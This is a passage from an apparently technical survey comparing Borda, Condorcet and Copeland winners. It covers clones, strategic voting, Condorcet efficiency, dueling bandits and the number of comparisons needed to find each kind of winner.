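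Maskin therefore proposes relaxing Kenneth Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The relaxed version also lets the group's ranking depend on how many options each voter puts between them. He proves that Borda is the only voting rule that meets this condition together with several others that almost all voting rules meet. One of those others is a mild form of consistency, which applies only when separate groups have identical rankings of all the options.

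Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy the relaxed condition and other sensible requirements but differ greatly from the Borda rule. However, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that Maskin's conditions force the Borda rule when there are more than three candidates and a finite number of voters.

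Clones are a serious problem for this argument. If B′ is a copy of B, a ballot that reads B-B′-A gives no more information about how strongly the voter prefers B to A than one that reads B-A, but the Borda rule counts an extra step between B and A. Maskin's assumption that the options are interchangeable is reasonable for a society that chooses its voting rule before it knows who will run. But once the rule is in place, people who know it can choose which options to add.

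Voters can also exaggerate how strongly they prefer one option to another. If A's three supporters in the five-voter example rank C above B, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A wins. The supporters lose nothing by doing this, because A is their first choice.

### When voters make mistakes

Votes can express judgments as well as preferences. Like members of a jury, voters may all be trying to identify the same best option but sometimes get it wrong. Condorcet argued that the option that beats all the others is then the most likely to be the best, but Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the Borda winner is sometimes the better estimate.

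We can use the five-voter example to work out when. Suppose A, B and C have a true order, all six orders are equally likely at the start, and each vote in a head-to-head contest is independently correct with probability p. Five voters and three contests make 15 votes. If an order agrees with a of these votes, the probability of the votes given that order is pᵃ(1−p)¹⁵⁻ᵃ.

| Possible true order | Votes that agree with it, out of 15 |
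|---|---|
| A-B-C | 11 |
| A-C-B | 6 |
| B-A-C | 10 |
| B-C-A | 9 |
| C-A-B | 5 |
| C-B-A | 4 |

The most likely order is A-B-C. But the probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of A-B-C and A-C-B, and A-C-B fits the data badly. The two orders that start with B, B-A-C and B-C-A, both fit fairly well. If p is 0.55, B is best with probability 44% and A with probability 40%. If p is 0.7, the probabilities are 37% for B and 62% for A. The two are equally likely to be best when p is about 0.594.

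The same thing happens with any number of options. When voters are barely better than chance, no single order is much more likely than the others, so we have to consider all the orders that put a given option first. These orders disagree about the other options in every possible way, so votes in contests between the others cancel out. This leaves only the votes the option itself received, and their total is its Borda points. When voters are very reliable, the order that agrees with the most votes is far more likely than the rest. Kemeny's rule chooses this order, which always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

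This is a good argument for Borda when judges are unreliable and the question has a right answer. In the example, the best-fitting order agrees with 11 of the 15 votes, or 73%. That is weak evidence of reliability, because there are only five voters and the order was chosen to fit their votes, but it favours A. The calculation also treats each vote as separate evidence. Votes on a copy of B mostly repeat the votes on B, so a pool full of copies would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The argument doesn't apply if voters disagree because they want different things, since there is then no true order to estimate.

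### When a majority's first choice loses

The Borda winner can differ from the option that most voters rank first. In the five-voter example, three voters rank A first, but B is the Borda winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this result counterintuitive and argue that an option most people rank first should always be chosen. This matters to them because the usual way of training language models on human comparisons favours the Borda winner under certain conditions.

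With more options, an option can lose even when a much larger majority ranks it first. Suppose a share m of voters rank X first and Y second, and everyone else ranks Y first and X last. Y gains K−1 points on X from each voter in the second group and loses one point to X from each voter in the first, so Y wins whenever m is less than (K−1)/K. This threshold is two thirds with three options and 90% with ten, so with ten options, X can lose even if 89% of voters rank it first.

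A defender of Borda can point out that in such cases Y is everyone's first or second choice, while some voters rank X last. This argument is more convincing if the options those voters rank between Y and X are real alternatives, because they may then be much worse off with X. If the options are copies of Y, the ballots show only that a small minority prefers Y to X.

No other points system always avoids the problem, though some do in the five-voter example, where A would win if second place were worth less than a third as much as first place. But Van Newenhizen (1992), in *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle*, proved that Borda is the points system most likely to rank a Condorcet winner first if every possible set of ballots is equally likely.

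Some voting rules use Borda scores and still always elect the Condorcet winner. Baldwin's rule removes the option with the lowest score, recalculates the scores without it and repeats. Nanson's rule removes every option whose score is average or below. A Condorcet winner wins more than half the votes in each contest, so its score is above 1/2. The average over all options is exactly 1/2, so neither rule can eliminate the Condorcet winner. In the five-voter example, both rules remove C and then choose A. According to Goto and Nakada, the University of Melbourne has used such rules, and Marquette, Michigan, used them until they were repealed in 1933 because counting was costly and complex.

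## The Copeland winner: the option that beats the most others

The *Copeland score* of an option is the number of other options it beats, and a *Copeland winner* is an option with the highest score. In the five-voter example, A beats both of its opponents, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins with a score of 2. Zoghi and colleagues also normalise the score, dividing it by K−1 to get the share of opponents that an option beats. On this scale A scores 1, B 0.5 and C 0.

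A Condorcet winner is always the only Copeland winner. It beats all K−1 of its opponents, while every other option loses to it and so beats at most K−2. If there is no Condorcet winner, some option still has the highest number of wins, so a Copeland winner always exists. This is why Zoghi and colleagues chose the Copeland winner for dueling bandits. When there is no Condorcet winner, an algorithm that looks for one may reach no decision, even after many comparisons.

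Definitions differ in how they count a tie between two options. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, suggests the usual treatment, which gives each option half a win. *Split Cycle* (2020) subtracts an option's losses from its wins, which puts the options in the same order as counting ties as half a win. Zoghi and colleagues count only outright wins, but they assume that no two options tie, because complex search engines are unlikely to be exactly equal.

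The way ties are scored can change the Copeland winner. Suppose X beats Y and ties with Z and W, while Y beats Z and W. If only outright wins count, Y comes first with 2, even though X is unbeaten. If a tie counts as half a win, X and Y both score 2. Llull's original rule gave both options a full point for a tie, so X would come first with 3.

### Ties for first place

In a three-way cycle, each option beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners. With four options, no pairwise ties and no Condorcet winner, there is also always a tie for first place. There are six pairwise contests, so there are six wins in total. No option has three wins, because it would then be a Condorcet winner. If only one option had two wins, the other three would have at most one each, and the total would be at most five. So at least two options have two wins. In the 15-voter example from the discussion of staying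 home, X and Z have two wins each, and W and Y have one each.

With three or four options and no pairwise ties, the Copeland rule names a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. With five or more, it can name one even when there isn't. In *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score*, Malinovsky and Moon (2022) studied tournaments in which a fair coin decides every contest. With four players, someone wins every match 50% of the time, and only then is there a sole top scorer. With five, someone wins every match only 31.3% of the time, but there is a sole top scorer 58.6% of the time. Counting wins therefore picks a single winner in about 40% of the five-player tournaments that have no unbeaten player. The chance of a sole top scorer stays near 60% up to 12 players and reaches 78% with 100. Malinovsky and Moon proved that it tends to 1 as the number of players grows.

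The same voters decide every contest in an election, so the majorities are not independent of one another. *Split Cycle* simulated elections with random ballots and a practically unlimited number of voters. The average number of Copeland winners was 1.17 with three options, 1.31 with ten and 1.25 with thirty. Under most voting rules, a tie for first place requires exactly equal vote totals or margins, which becomes rare as the electorate grows. Copeland ties don't become rare in this way. If three of K options form a cycle and each beats every option outside it, they tie at K−2 wins, however many people vote.

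A practical version of the rule therefore needs a tie-break. Holliday proposes one for elections with four finalists, like those in Alaska. It picks the option with the smallest loss among those with the most wins. In the 15-voter example, X lost to Z by 7 votes and Z lost to W by 5, so Z wins. The reasoning is that Z came closer to winning all three of its contests. But this tie-break uses the margins of victory, which the Copeland score ignores.

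### A winner that loses nine times in ten

Five options are enough to produce a sole Copeland winner that is not a Condorcet winner. Each cell below shows how often the row's option beats the column's option.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 3 |
| **B** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2 |
| **C** | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 2 |
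| **D** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2 |
| **E** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |

A is the Copeland winner because it narrowly beats three opponents, although it loses to E nine times in ten and has the fourth-highest average win rate.

No set of ballots could produce these numbers, because A, B and E violate the triangle inequality. But ballots can produce the same wins and losses, since David McGarvey proved in 1953 that they can produce any pattern of wins and losses. His construction uses two voters for each pair of options, both of whom rank the pair's winner directly above its loser. One voter puts the pair at the top and the other puts it at the bottom, and they rank the remaining options in opposite orders, so they cancel out in every other contest. Five options make ten pairs, so this takes 20 voters, and every contest ends 11 to 9. A is again the only Copeland winner,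 and the Copeland scores are unchanged, even though A's loss to E is now as narrow as its wins.

### Only the side of one half counts

If A beat B with probability 0.501 instead of 0.55, A would still have three wins. If that probability then fell from 0.501 to 0.499, A would have two wins and B would have three, so B would be the sole winner. The average win rates of A and B would change by only 0.0005 each. By the formula given earlier, it takes about 1.5 million comparisons to establish which side of 1/2 such a probability lies on, with a 5% chance of error.

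Whether an option is the Copeland winner also depends on the contests between the other options, because its rivals can gain wins from one another. If B beat D instead of narrowly losing to it, B would tie with A at 3, even though A's own results hadn't changed. Contests between the other options can't affect whether an option is the Condorcet winner.

*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) considers it a key drawback that even the narrowest win earns a full point. Its modified score gives an option a full point only for a win rate above 0.5 + β, where β is a chosen threshold. If neither option exceeds that rate, each gets half a point. With β = 0.06, all the 0.55 results in the table become draws. B then comes first with 3 points, and A falls to fourth with 1.5.

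However, the modified rule can reject a Condorcet winner. In the ten-design example, c beats all nine opponents with probability 0.51, so it now gets nine draws and 4.5 points. Design b draws with c and beats the other eight, for 8.5 points. The sudden jumps also remain, but move from 0.5 to the two edges of the band that counts as a draw.

### The Smith set and the uncovered set

The main argument for the Copeland winner is that it extends the Condorcet idea to majorities that form cycles. If no option beats all the others, it seems natural to look for one that beats as many as possible. Two other extensions of the same idea each pick out a group of options. In contests without ties, every Copeland winner belongs to both groups, as Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2020) note in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*.

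The *Smith set*, also called the top cycle, is the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The *uncovered set*, which is usually smaller than the Smith set, contains the options that no other option covers.

Suppose three voters rank four options W-X-Y-Z, Y-Z-W-X and Z-W-X-Y. The majorities are as follows:

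| Option | Beats | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | X, Y | 2 |
| **X** | Y | 1 |
| **Y** | Z | 1 |
| **Z** | W, X | 2 |

The Smith set contains all four options, because W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. It includes X even though all three voters prefer W to X. The uncovered set excludes X, because W beats X and also beats Y, the only option that X beats. The Copeland winners are W and Z.

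A Copeland winner can't be covered, because an option that covered it would beat it and every option it beats, and would therefore have more wins. An uncovered option must also be in the Smith set. Options outside that set can beat only each other, while every member of the set beats all of them and so covers them.

If an option x beats a Copeland winner, then the Copeland winner beats something that beats x. In the five-option example, E beats A, but A's defenders can point out that A beats B, C and D, which all beat E. The other four options, even E, can be defended in the same way, because none of the five covers another.

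When there are many options, these sets may exclude few or none of them. Brill and colleagues cite a proof that both sets are likely to contain every option in a large tournament where coin tosses decide the pairwise contests. The simulations in *Split Cycle* used ballots instead, and with thirty options the Smith set averaged 22.9 members and the uncovered set averaged 6.8.

The case for choosing the Copeland winner from these sets therefore depends on counting every win equally. Majority rule is a reason to ignore the margin when there are only two options, but it doesn't explain why A's narrow win over C should make up for its heavy loss to E. Someone who thinks the win shouldn't make up for the loss will want a rule that takes account of margins.

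### Clones

Copies of losing options can't make a Condorcet winner lose, but they can change the result when there isn't one. Each copy adds a win to every option that beats the original. In the five-option example, B, C and D all beat E, so one extra copy of E gives each of them a third win and ties them with A. A second extra copy gives them four wins each, while A still has three.

These copies hurt A because they beat it. As *Split Cycle* shows, a newcomer that loses to the current winner can't make an existing rival win instead, because the current winner gains one win and each rival gains at most one. The newcomer itself may still come first if it beats enough of the others.

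*Cloning in Elections* proves that, with an odd number of voters, an option can win a Copeland election after cloning if and only if no other option covers it. If x covers y, then x beats everything that y beats, so a copy of a third option never helps y more than x. Copies of x or y don't raise y's score to x's either.

Even E, which has the lowest score of the five options, can win with enough copies. Suppose there are six copies of E and five of A. Each E beats all five As, and the six Es average 2.5 wins against one another, so at least one E scores 7.5 or more. Each A beats B, C, D and at most four other As, so it scores at most 7. B, C and D each beat the six Es and one other option, so they also score 7. One of the Es therefore wins, however the copies do against each other.

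### Borda scores under Copeland's name

Some papers use Copeland's name for a method that finds the Borda winner. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) analyses a "Copeland counting algorithm" that ranks options by how many individual comparisons they win. The algorithm is meant to recover the ranking by average win rate, which is the Borda criterion. The paper mentions that the algorithm can be seen as a special case of the Borda count.

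In the five-voter example, if every voter compares every pair, the number of comparisons an option wins is its Borda score. Shah and Wainwright's algorithm therefore puts B first, while the Copeland winner is A. Counting comparisons won gives the same totals as counting contests won when each pair meets only once, as in many sports tournaments, which may be how the name spread. But if the outcomes are noisy, an option's expected number of wins in such a tournament is the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the others, so the count still estimates the Borda score.

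The name matters because it can mislead readers about what Shah and Wainwright prove. Their algorithm needs no assumptions about the preference matrix, and no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor, but these guarantees are for finding the options with the highest average win rates. A reader who thinks they apply to Copeland winners would expect the algorithm to find A in the five-option example, but with enough data it finds B.

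*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) also cites Shah and Wainwright for the "classic Copeland counting" that it uses to rank texts by a language model's preferences. The model compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the two outcomes. With only two comparisons per pair and no draws, the Copeland and Borda methods give the same ranking, so the label doesn't affect the result. With three or more comparisons per pair, the rankings can differ, because a 2–1 result counts as a full win under Copeland but only two thirds of a win under Borda.

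A similar confusion can arise in adversarial dueling bandits, where the results of duels need not follow fixed probabilities and may change arbitrarily from round to round. One seemingly natural measure of an option's loss in a round is the share of opponents that beat it. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* shows that ranking options from lowest to highest total loss gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. If we treat each of the five voters as one round, A loses to both opponents in two rounds, for a total loss of 2. B loses to one of its two opponents in three rounds, for a total of 1.5. C's total is 4, so B ranks first.

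To find the Copeland winner, we add up each pair's results over all rounds and then see which option is ahead. A is ahead of both B and C, so its loss is zero. But under this definition, no learner can guarantee low regret. Suppose two options are level before the last round, and whichever wins their final duel will be the sole Copeland winner. If a coin toss decides that duel, a learner can do no better than guess which option to play. A wrong guess adds at least 1/(K−1) to the regret in every round, including the earlier ones, so the expected regret over T rounds is at least T/(2(K−1)).

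## When the three winners agree, and how far apart they can be

A Condorcet winner beats every other option, so it always has the most wins and is also the Copeland winner, but there may be no Condorcet winner. The Borda winner can differ from both. Some kinds of data rule this out, and the rest limit how large the disagreement can be.

### What holds for any preference matrix

A Condorcet winner's Borda score is above 1/2, and the average over all options is exactly 1/2, so a Condorcet winner can't come last by Borda score, and Baldwin's and Nanson's rules never eliminate it. A Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other one, has a win rate below 1/2 in every contest, so its Borda score is below 1/2 and it can't be the Borda winner.

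In a common textbook example, the people of Tennessee vote on where to put the state capital, and everyone wants it as close to home as possible.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Memphis | Nashville | Chattanooga | Knoxville |
| 26% | Nashville | Chattanooga | Knoxville | Memphis |
| 15% | Chattanooga | Knoxville | Nashville | Memphis |
| 17% | Knoxville | Chattanooga | Nashville | Memphis |

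Memphis has the most first choices but loses every head-to-head contest by 58% to 42%, which makes it the Condorcet loser. Nashville beats all three other cities. The Borda scores are 0.647 for Nashville, 0.577 for Chattanooga, 0.420 for Memphis and 0.357 for Knoxville, so Memphis comes third. Saari (1985), in *The Optimal Ranking Method in the Borda Count*, showed that Borda is the only points system that never puts a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first.

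The guarantee for Condorcet winners is weak when there are many options, because a Condorcet winner can still have the second-lowest Borda score. Suppose 51% of voters rank c first and l last, and the other 49% rank c last and l just above it. Eight other options, which are even with one another, fill the remaining places. Option c is the Condorcet winner and has a Borda score of 0.51. Each of the eight loses narrowly to c, but every voter ranks it above l, and it scores 0.554. Only l, at 0.054, scores less than c.

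### Copeland winners can come last

If there is no Condorcet winner, the Copeland winner's Borda score can be below 1/2. This is the case in the five-option example:

| | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 2 | 0.6750 |
| **D** | 2 | 0.5125 |
| **E** | 1 | 0.4500 |
| **A** | 3 | 0.4375 |
| **C** | 2 | 0.4250 |

If B beats C with probability 0.80 instead of 0.90, C's score rises to 0.45, which puts A last even though every contest still has the same winner.

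No electorate could produce these exact win rates, but a set of ballots can produce the same two rankings. One way to build it is to add one of McGarvey's pairs of voters for every 0.05 of the gap in each contest, which takes 62 voters. B then has 136 Borda points, D has 125, C and E have 120 each, and A has 119. A is still the only Copeland winner.

However, a Copeland winner's Borda score is always above 1/4 if no two options tie. Options then beat half their opponents on average, so a Copeland winner beats at least half of its opponents, each with a win rate above 1/2. The score can be very close to 1/4. For example, in a three-way cycle where A barely beats B and always loses to C, all three options are Copeland winners, and A scores just over 1/4.

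Saari and Merlin (1996) used geometry in *The Copeland method* to characterize all possible relationships between Copeland rankings and the rankings from points systems, including Borda's.

To extend the Condorcet idea to cycles, Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed choosing the option that could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots. *A comparison of Dodgson's method and the Borda count* (Ratliff, 2002) proves that with four or more options, Dodgson's winner can also finish anywhere in the Borda ranking, even last. The proof starts with a large set of ballots that gives every option the same number of Borda points but produces a strong cycle of majorities. It then adds a much smaller set that determines the Borda ranking without reversing any of those majorities.

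Ballots that cancel out in this way also help explain why the winners differ in the five-voter example. If six more voters arrive, two for each of the rankings A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C, each option gains six points, so B still leads A by one point. But four of the six prefer B to A, so B now beats A by six votes to five. B also beats C by seven to four, which makes it the Condorcet winner as well as the Borda winner. A supporter of Borda can say that the new rankings balance out and should not affect the result, while a supporter of Condorcet can reply that most of the new voters prefer B to A, which is a good reason to change the choice between those two.

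### Conditions that guarantee agreement

In the Bradley–Terry model, all three definitions always pick the same option. Let a be the option with the highest r. For any other option i and any opponent j, r(a) − r(j) ≥ r(i) − r(j). The logistic function increases with this difference, so P(a,j) ≥ P(i,j). Since a does at least as well as i against every opponent, it has the higher average. The same argument works for any two options, so the whole Borda ranking follows the order of r. It also works for any other increasing function in place of the logistic one.

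The win rates in Liu and colleagues' model of labelers also follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with r equal to the logarithm of a response's weight. In a large enough population of such labelers, the response with the highest weight therefore wins under all three definitions.

A weaker condition is *strong stochastic transitivity*. It requires that the options can be ranked so that, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, the probability that i beats k is at least as high as the probability that i beats j and the probability that j beats k. Bradley–Terry win rates satisfy this because r(i) − r(k) is the sum of r(i) − r(j) and r(j) − r(k), neither of which is negative. Win rates can also satisfy it without fitting the Bradley–Terry model. If i beats j, j beats k and i beats k, all with probability 0.6, strong stochastic transitivity holds, but the Bradley–Terry model would require i to beat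 k with probability 0.69.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* proves that a Condorcet winner is also a Borda winner under this condition. Let a be the top option, i another option, and j an opponent of both. If i ranks above j, the condition gives P(a,j) ≥ P(i,j). If i ranks below j, then P(i,j) ≤ 1/2 ≤ P(a,j). Either way, a does at least as well as i against j.

A consistent majority order does not guarantee that the three winners agree. In the five-voter example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, but the Borda winner is B. The example even meets an intermediate condition, which requires A to beat C with at least the smaller of two probabilities, that A beats B (0.6) and that B beats C (1.0). A beats C with probability 0.6. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least the larger probability, so A would have to beat C every time.

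Both proofs work by showing that a does at least as well against every opponent as any other option does. Suk and Agarwal study this property on its own, as the *general identifiability condition*. It doesn't restrict how the other options compare with one another. For example, a could beat x, y and z with probability 0.9 each, while those three beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.6. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because x, y and z have no consistent order, but a is still the winner by all three definitions.

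The condition is met when the same row of the preference matrix has the highest entry, or ties for it, in every column. The five-voter example fails because row A has the highest entry in columns A and B, but row B has the highest in column C.

### Winning under every weighting

The general identifiability condition holds exactly when the same option has the highest weighted Borda score, possibly tied, under every weighting of the opponents. If the condition holds, some option a does at least as well against each opponent as any other option i does, so a also does at least as well as i in any weighted average over opponents. Conversely, suppose a has the highest score under every weighting. Then it has the highest score when all the weight is on a single opponent j, so no option does better than a against j. This is true for every j, so the condition holds.

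Suk and Agarwal use a similar fact in their analysis of regret. An option's shortfall is a weighted average of its shortfalls against individual opponents, so it is largest when all the weight is on the opponent against which the option falls shortest.

If this condition holds, someone who doesn't know which opponents will matter can therefore rely on the winner. Agreement between the Condorcet and Borda winners is weaker evidence. Suppose four voters rank A-B-C and one ranks B-C-A. A is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, with a Borda score of 0.8 to B's 0.6. But all five voters prefer B to C, while only four prefer A to C, so B has the higher weighted score when C makes up more than 60% of the pool.

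At the other extreme, an option may win under some weightings but not all. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) characterizes the choices it calls ordinally efficient as those that maximize a weighted average of this kind. In the five-option example, every option can win with suitable weights. A wins if the weight is split equally between B and D, B wins if it is all on C, C wins with 90% on D and 10% on E, D wins with 90% on B and 10% on E, and E wins if it is all on A. Nehring proposes letting the weights depend on voters' preferences, because equal weights make the result too sensitive to clones and to options that everyone likes less than some other option.

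### The largest disagreement with ranked ballots

With K options, a Condorcet winner can beat the Borda winner with any majority below (K−1)/K of the vote. For example, if a share p of voters, more than half, rank c first and b second, and everyone else ranks b first and c last, then c is the Condorcet winner, but b is the Borda winner whenever p is below (K−1)/K.

If a share p of voters prefers the Condorcet winner c to another option b, then b's Borda lead over c, per voter, is at most (1 − p)(K − 1) − p, where K is the number of options. This is because each voter who prefers c gives it at least one more point than b, and each voter who prefers b gives it at most K−1 more points than c. So on any set of ballots, b can outscore c only if p is below (K−1)/K. With three options, a Condorcet winner that beats every opponent by at least two to one is always a Borda winner, possibly tied. With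 100 options, it needs at least 99% of the vote in each contest for the same guarantee.

The bound also gives the smallest examples in which the Condorcet winner, c, differs from the Borda winner, b. With three options, c must have more than half the vote against b but less than two thirds. Three or four voters can't split that way, so the smallest electorate is five, divided three to two. MacIver (2014) lists the same five ballots as an example that stops working if you remove an option or any one vote. With four options, the limit rises to three quarters, and three voters are enough. If two rank c-b-d-e and one ranks b-d-e-c, c beats every other option by two votes to one, but b has seven Borda points and c has six.

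We can also measure disagreement in Borda points. In *A Borda Measure for Social Choice Functions*, Le Breton and Truchon divide the best Borda score among the options a rule chooses by the Borda winner's score, and look for the ballots that make this ratio smallest. A Condorcet winner's average win rate is above 1/2. Any other option loses to it, so that option's average is below (1/2 + K − 2)/(K − 1). The ratio for a Condorcet winner is therefore always above (K−1)/(2K−3), which is 0.67 with three options, 0.53 with ten, and close to 1/2 with very many. With the ballots above, the ratio approaches this limit as p falls toward 1/2.

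The Condorcet winner c always has more than half the Borda score of the Borda winner b. The two measures of disagreement cannot both be large. When c beats b by a wide margin, c also has a high average win rate, so b's Borda score can be only slightly higher. When c barely wins, b's score can be much higher, as in the ten-design example, where b scores 0.943 and c scores 0.51.

### The largest disagreement without ballots

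If all voters prefer c to b, c gets more points than b on every ballot, so b can't be the Borda winner. Noisy win rates have no such restriction. With five or more options, the Borda winner can lose to the Condorcet winner every time:

| | c | b | x | y | z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **c** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.6625 |
| **b** | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.7500 |
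| **x** | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3625 |
| **y** | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3625 |
| **z** | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3625 |

Let p be the probability that c beats b when there are K options. The best case for b is that it always beats the other K − 2 options, while c beats each of them barely more than half the time. Then b has the higher Borda score only if 1 − p + K − 2 > p + (K − 2)/2, or p < K/4. With three options, the limit on p is 0.75. With four it is 1, so b can lose to c almost every time and still have the higher score. With five or more there is no limit, so b can lose to c every time.

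Results like these are more likely for strategies in a game than for products that people rank. A strategy may beat nearly every other strategy but have one weakness that a mediocre rival can exploit. Whether to choose it then depends on how often it will face that rival.

### How often Borda finds the Condorcet winner

The *Condorcet efficiency* of a voting rule is the probability that it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. For three options and a very large electorate, the formula in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?*, by Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker, gives Borda an efficiency of 41/45, or 91.1%. The formula applies when every way of dividing the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely.

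But Borda is not the best points system under this assumption. Van Newenhizen's theorem, mentioned earlier, says that it is, and Cervone and colleagues showed that the theorem is wrong. The highest efficiency comes from making second place worth about 37% as much as first, where Borda makes it worth half. Their formulas give these percentages, for cases where a Condorcet winner exists:

| Value of second place, with first place worth 1 | Ranks all three as the majorities do | Gets only the winner right | Elects the Condorcet winner |
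|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (counting first choices only) | 56.1% | 32.0% | 88.1% |
| 0.37 | 78.7% | 13.9% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 82.2% | 8.9% | 91.1% |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding. Borda is the best system for getting the whole ranking right, while counting only first choices is the most likely to get the winner right but reverse the other two. The best system for finding the winner is a compromise between them. Borda is still the best at ranking any given pair, agreeing with the majority 91.0% of the time.

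Under impartial culture, in a three-option election with many voters, Borda is the points system most likely to pick the Condorcet winner when one exists. Gehrlein and Valognes, in *Condorcet Efficiency*, found the same over a broad range of other assumptions. They also let some voters be indifferent between options. The more such voters there are, the more likely a Condorcet winner is to exist, and the more likely every points system is to pick it. Making these voters break ties at random lowers both probabilities, which is a reason to let people answer "no preference".

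None of these figures is an estimate for real voters. If voters' rankings are noisy copies of one shared ranking, as in the Mallows model, strong stochastic transitivity holds and the two winners agree in a large enough electorate. But they can differ however many people vote if opinion is split into camps like those in the (K−1)/K example.

### Black's rule

In 1958 Duncan Black proposed, as a compromise, electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner if there isn't. This rule would almost never need the Borda scores in political elections, but it would need them in about a quarter of the online polls that *BallotRank* examined.

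Black's rule always names a winner, apart from exact ties, and never elects a Condorcet loser. But like any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, it lacks Borda's consistency when groups of voters merge. It also lacks Borda's guarantee that nobody can do better by staying home. Suppose five voters rank A-B-C and four rank B-C-A. A beats both of the others by five votes to four, so Black's rule elects A. Then two more voters arrive who rank C-A-B. C now beats A by six votes to five, A beats B by seven to four, and B beats C by nine to two. With no Condorcet winner, the rule uses Borda points and elects B, which has 13 points to A's 12 and C's 8. The two newcomers ranked B last, and would have got their second choice, A, if they had stayed home.

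Borda alone would have elected B both times. Minimax, a Condorcet rule that picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, would have elected A both times, since A's only defeat is by a single vote. The trouble with Black's rule here is that it switches abruptly between two criteria. The newcomers increased A's lead over B, but with their votes included A was no longer the Condorcet winner, so Black's rule used Borda scores instead and elected B.

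Clones can cause the same switch. In the ten-design example, Black's rule elects c. Suppose we replace c with three versions of it. Each still beats b and the eight weak designs with probability 0.51, and the three beat one another in a cycle with probability 2/3. There is now no Condorcet winner. Each version of c has a Borda score of 0.508 and b has 0.861, so Black's rule elects b, although a majority prefers any of the three to b. The Copeland rule would choose among the three versions of c, because each beats ten of its eleven opponents and b beats only eight.

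## How many comparisons it takes to find each winner

The three definitions also differ in how many comparisons a learner needs to find the winner. The differences can be very large, and no definition always requires the fewest comparisons.

### When one comparison settles a pair

Suppose first that there is no noise, so a single comparison shows which of two options beats the other. There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, but a learner looking for a Condorcet winner can skip most of them by holding a knockout tournament. Each comparison removes the loser, so after K−1 comparisons one option is left, and a Condorcet winner always survives. If the learner knows that a Condorcet winner exists, it can stop there. Otherwise it has to compare the champion with every option the champion hasn't met. In a balanced knockout the champion has already beaten at least ⌊log₂ K⌋ opponents (the brackets mean rounding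 down), so the total is at most

(K − 1) + (K − 1 − ⌊log₂ K⌋) = 2K − ⌊log₂ K⌋ − 2.

This means comparing 15 of the 45 pairs when there are ten options, and 192 of the 4,950 pairs when there are 100. *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem* (Procaccia, 2008) showed that no method can use fewer comparisons in the worst case. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016) traces this result back to 1997.

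Finding all the Copeland winners can require comparing every pair of options. Dey proves this by arranging an odd number K of options in a circle, where each beats the next (K−1)/2 options. They all have the same number of wins, so all are Copeland winners. Suppose the learner has skipped one pair, in which u beats v. If v beat u instead, v would have more wins than any other option and be the only winner. The learner can't tell which is the case without comparing u and v, and the same is true of every other pair.

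Naming just one Copeland winner is not much easier. If the learner names x, it can safely skip only the (K−1)/2 contests that x loses, because the loser of any other skipped contest might actually have won it, which would make that option the sole winner. That still leaves (K−1)²/2 comparisons. *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Arora and Kumar, 2026) cites a general proof that the number of comparisons needed grows as K² even for a single winner, including for methods that choose pairs at random.

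The same bounds hold for finding a Borda winner. When every entry in the matrix is 0 or 1, an option's Borda score is its Copeland score divided by K−1, so the Borda and Copeland winners are the same.

These are worst cases. Dey also shows that a learner can find the Copeland winners with roughly K × k comparisons, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the Smith set has at most k members.

### The Borda winner

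With noisy comparisons, a learner can often find the Borda winner without examining every pair, because duels with random opponents are enough to estimate a Borda score. It drops an option once its win rate in these duels is clearly below the leader's. Let s(i) be the Borda score of option i, and let b be the Borda winner. By the coin-tossing calculation in the background section, it takes about 1/(s(b) − s(i))² duels to rule out option i. Adding these up gives a total of about

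log(1/δ) × Σ 1/(s(b) − s(i))², summed over all options i except b,

apart from constants and a factor that grows extremely slowly. If every other option is at least 0.1 behind the winner, each costs about 100 comparisons times log(1/δ), and the total grows only in proportion to K.

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* proves a matching lower bound. Any method that finds the Borda winner with error probability at most δ, whatever the matrix, needs on average at least

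(1/90) × log(1/(2δ)) × Σ 1/(s(b) − s(i))²

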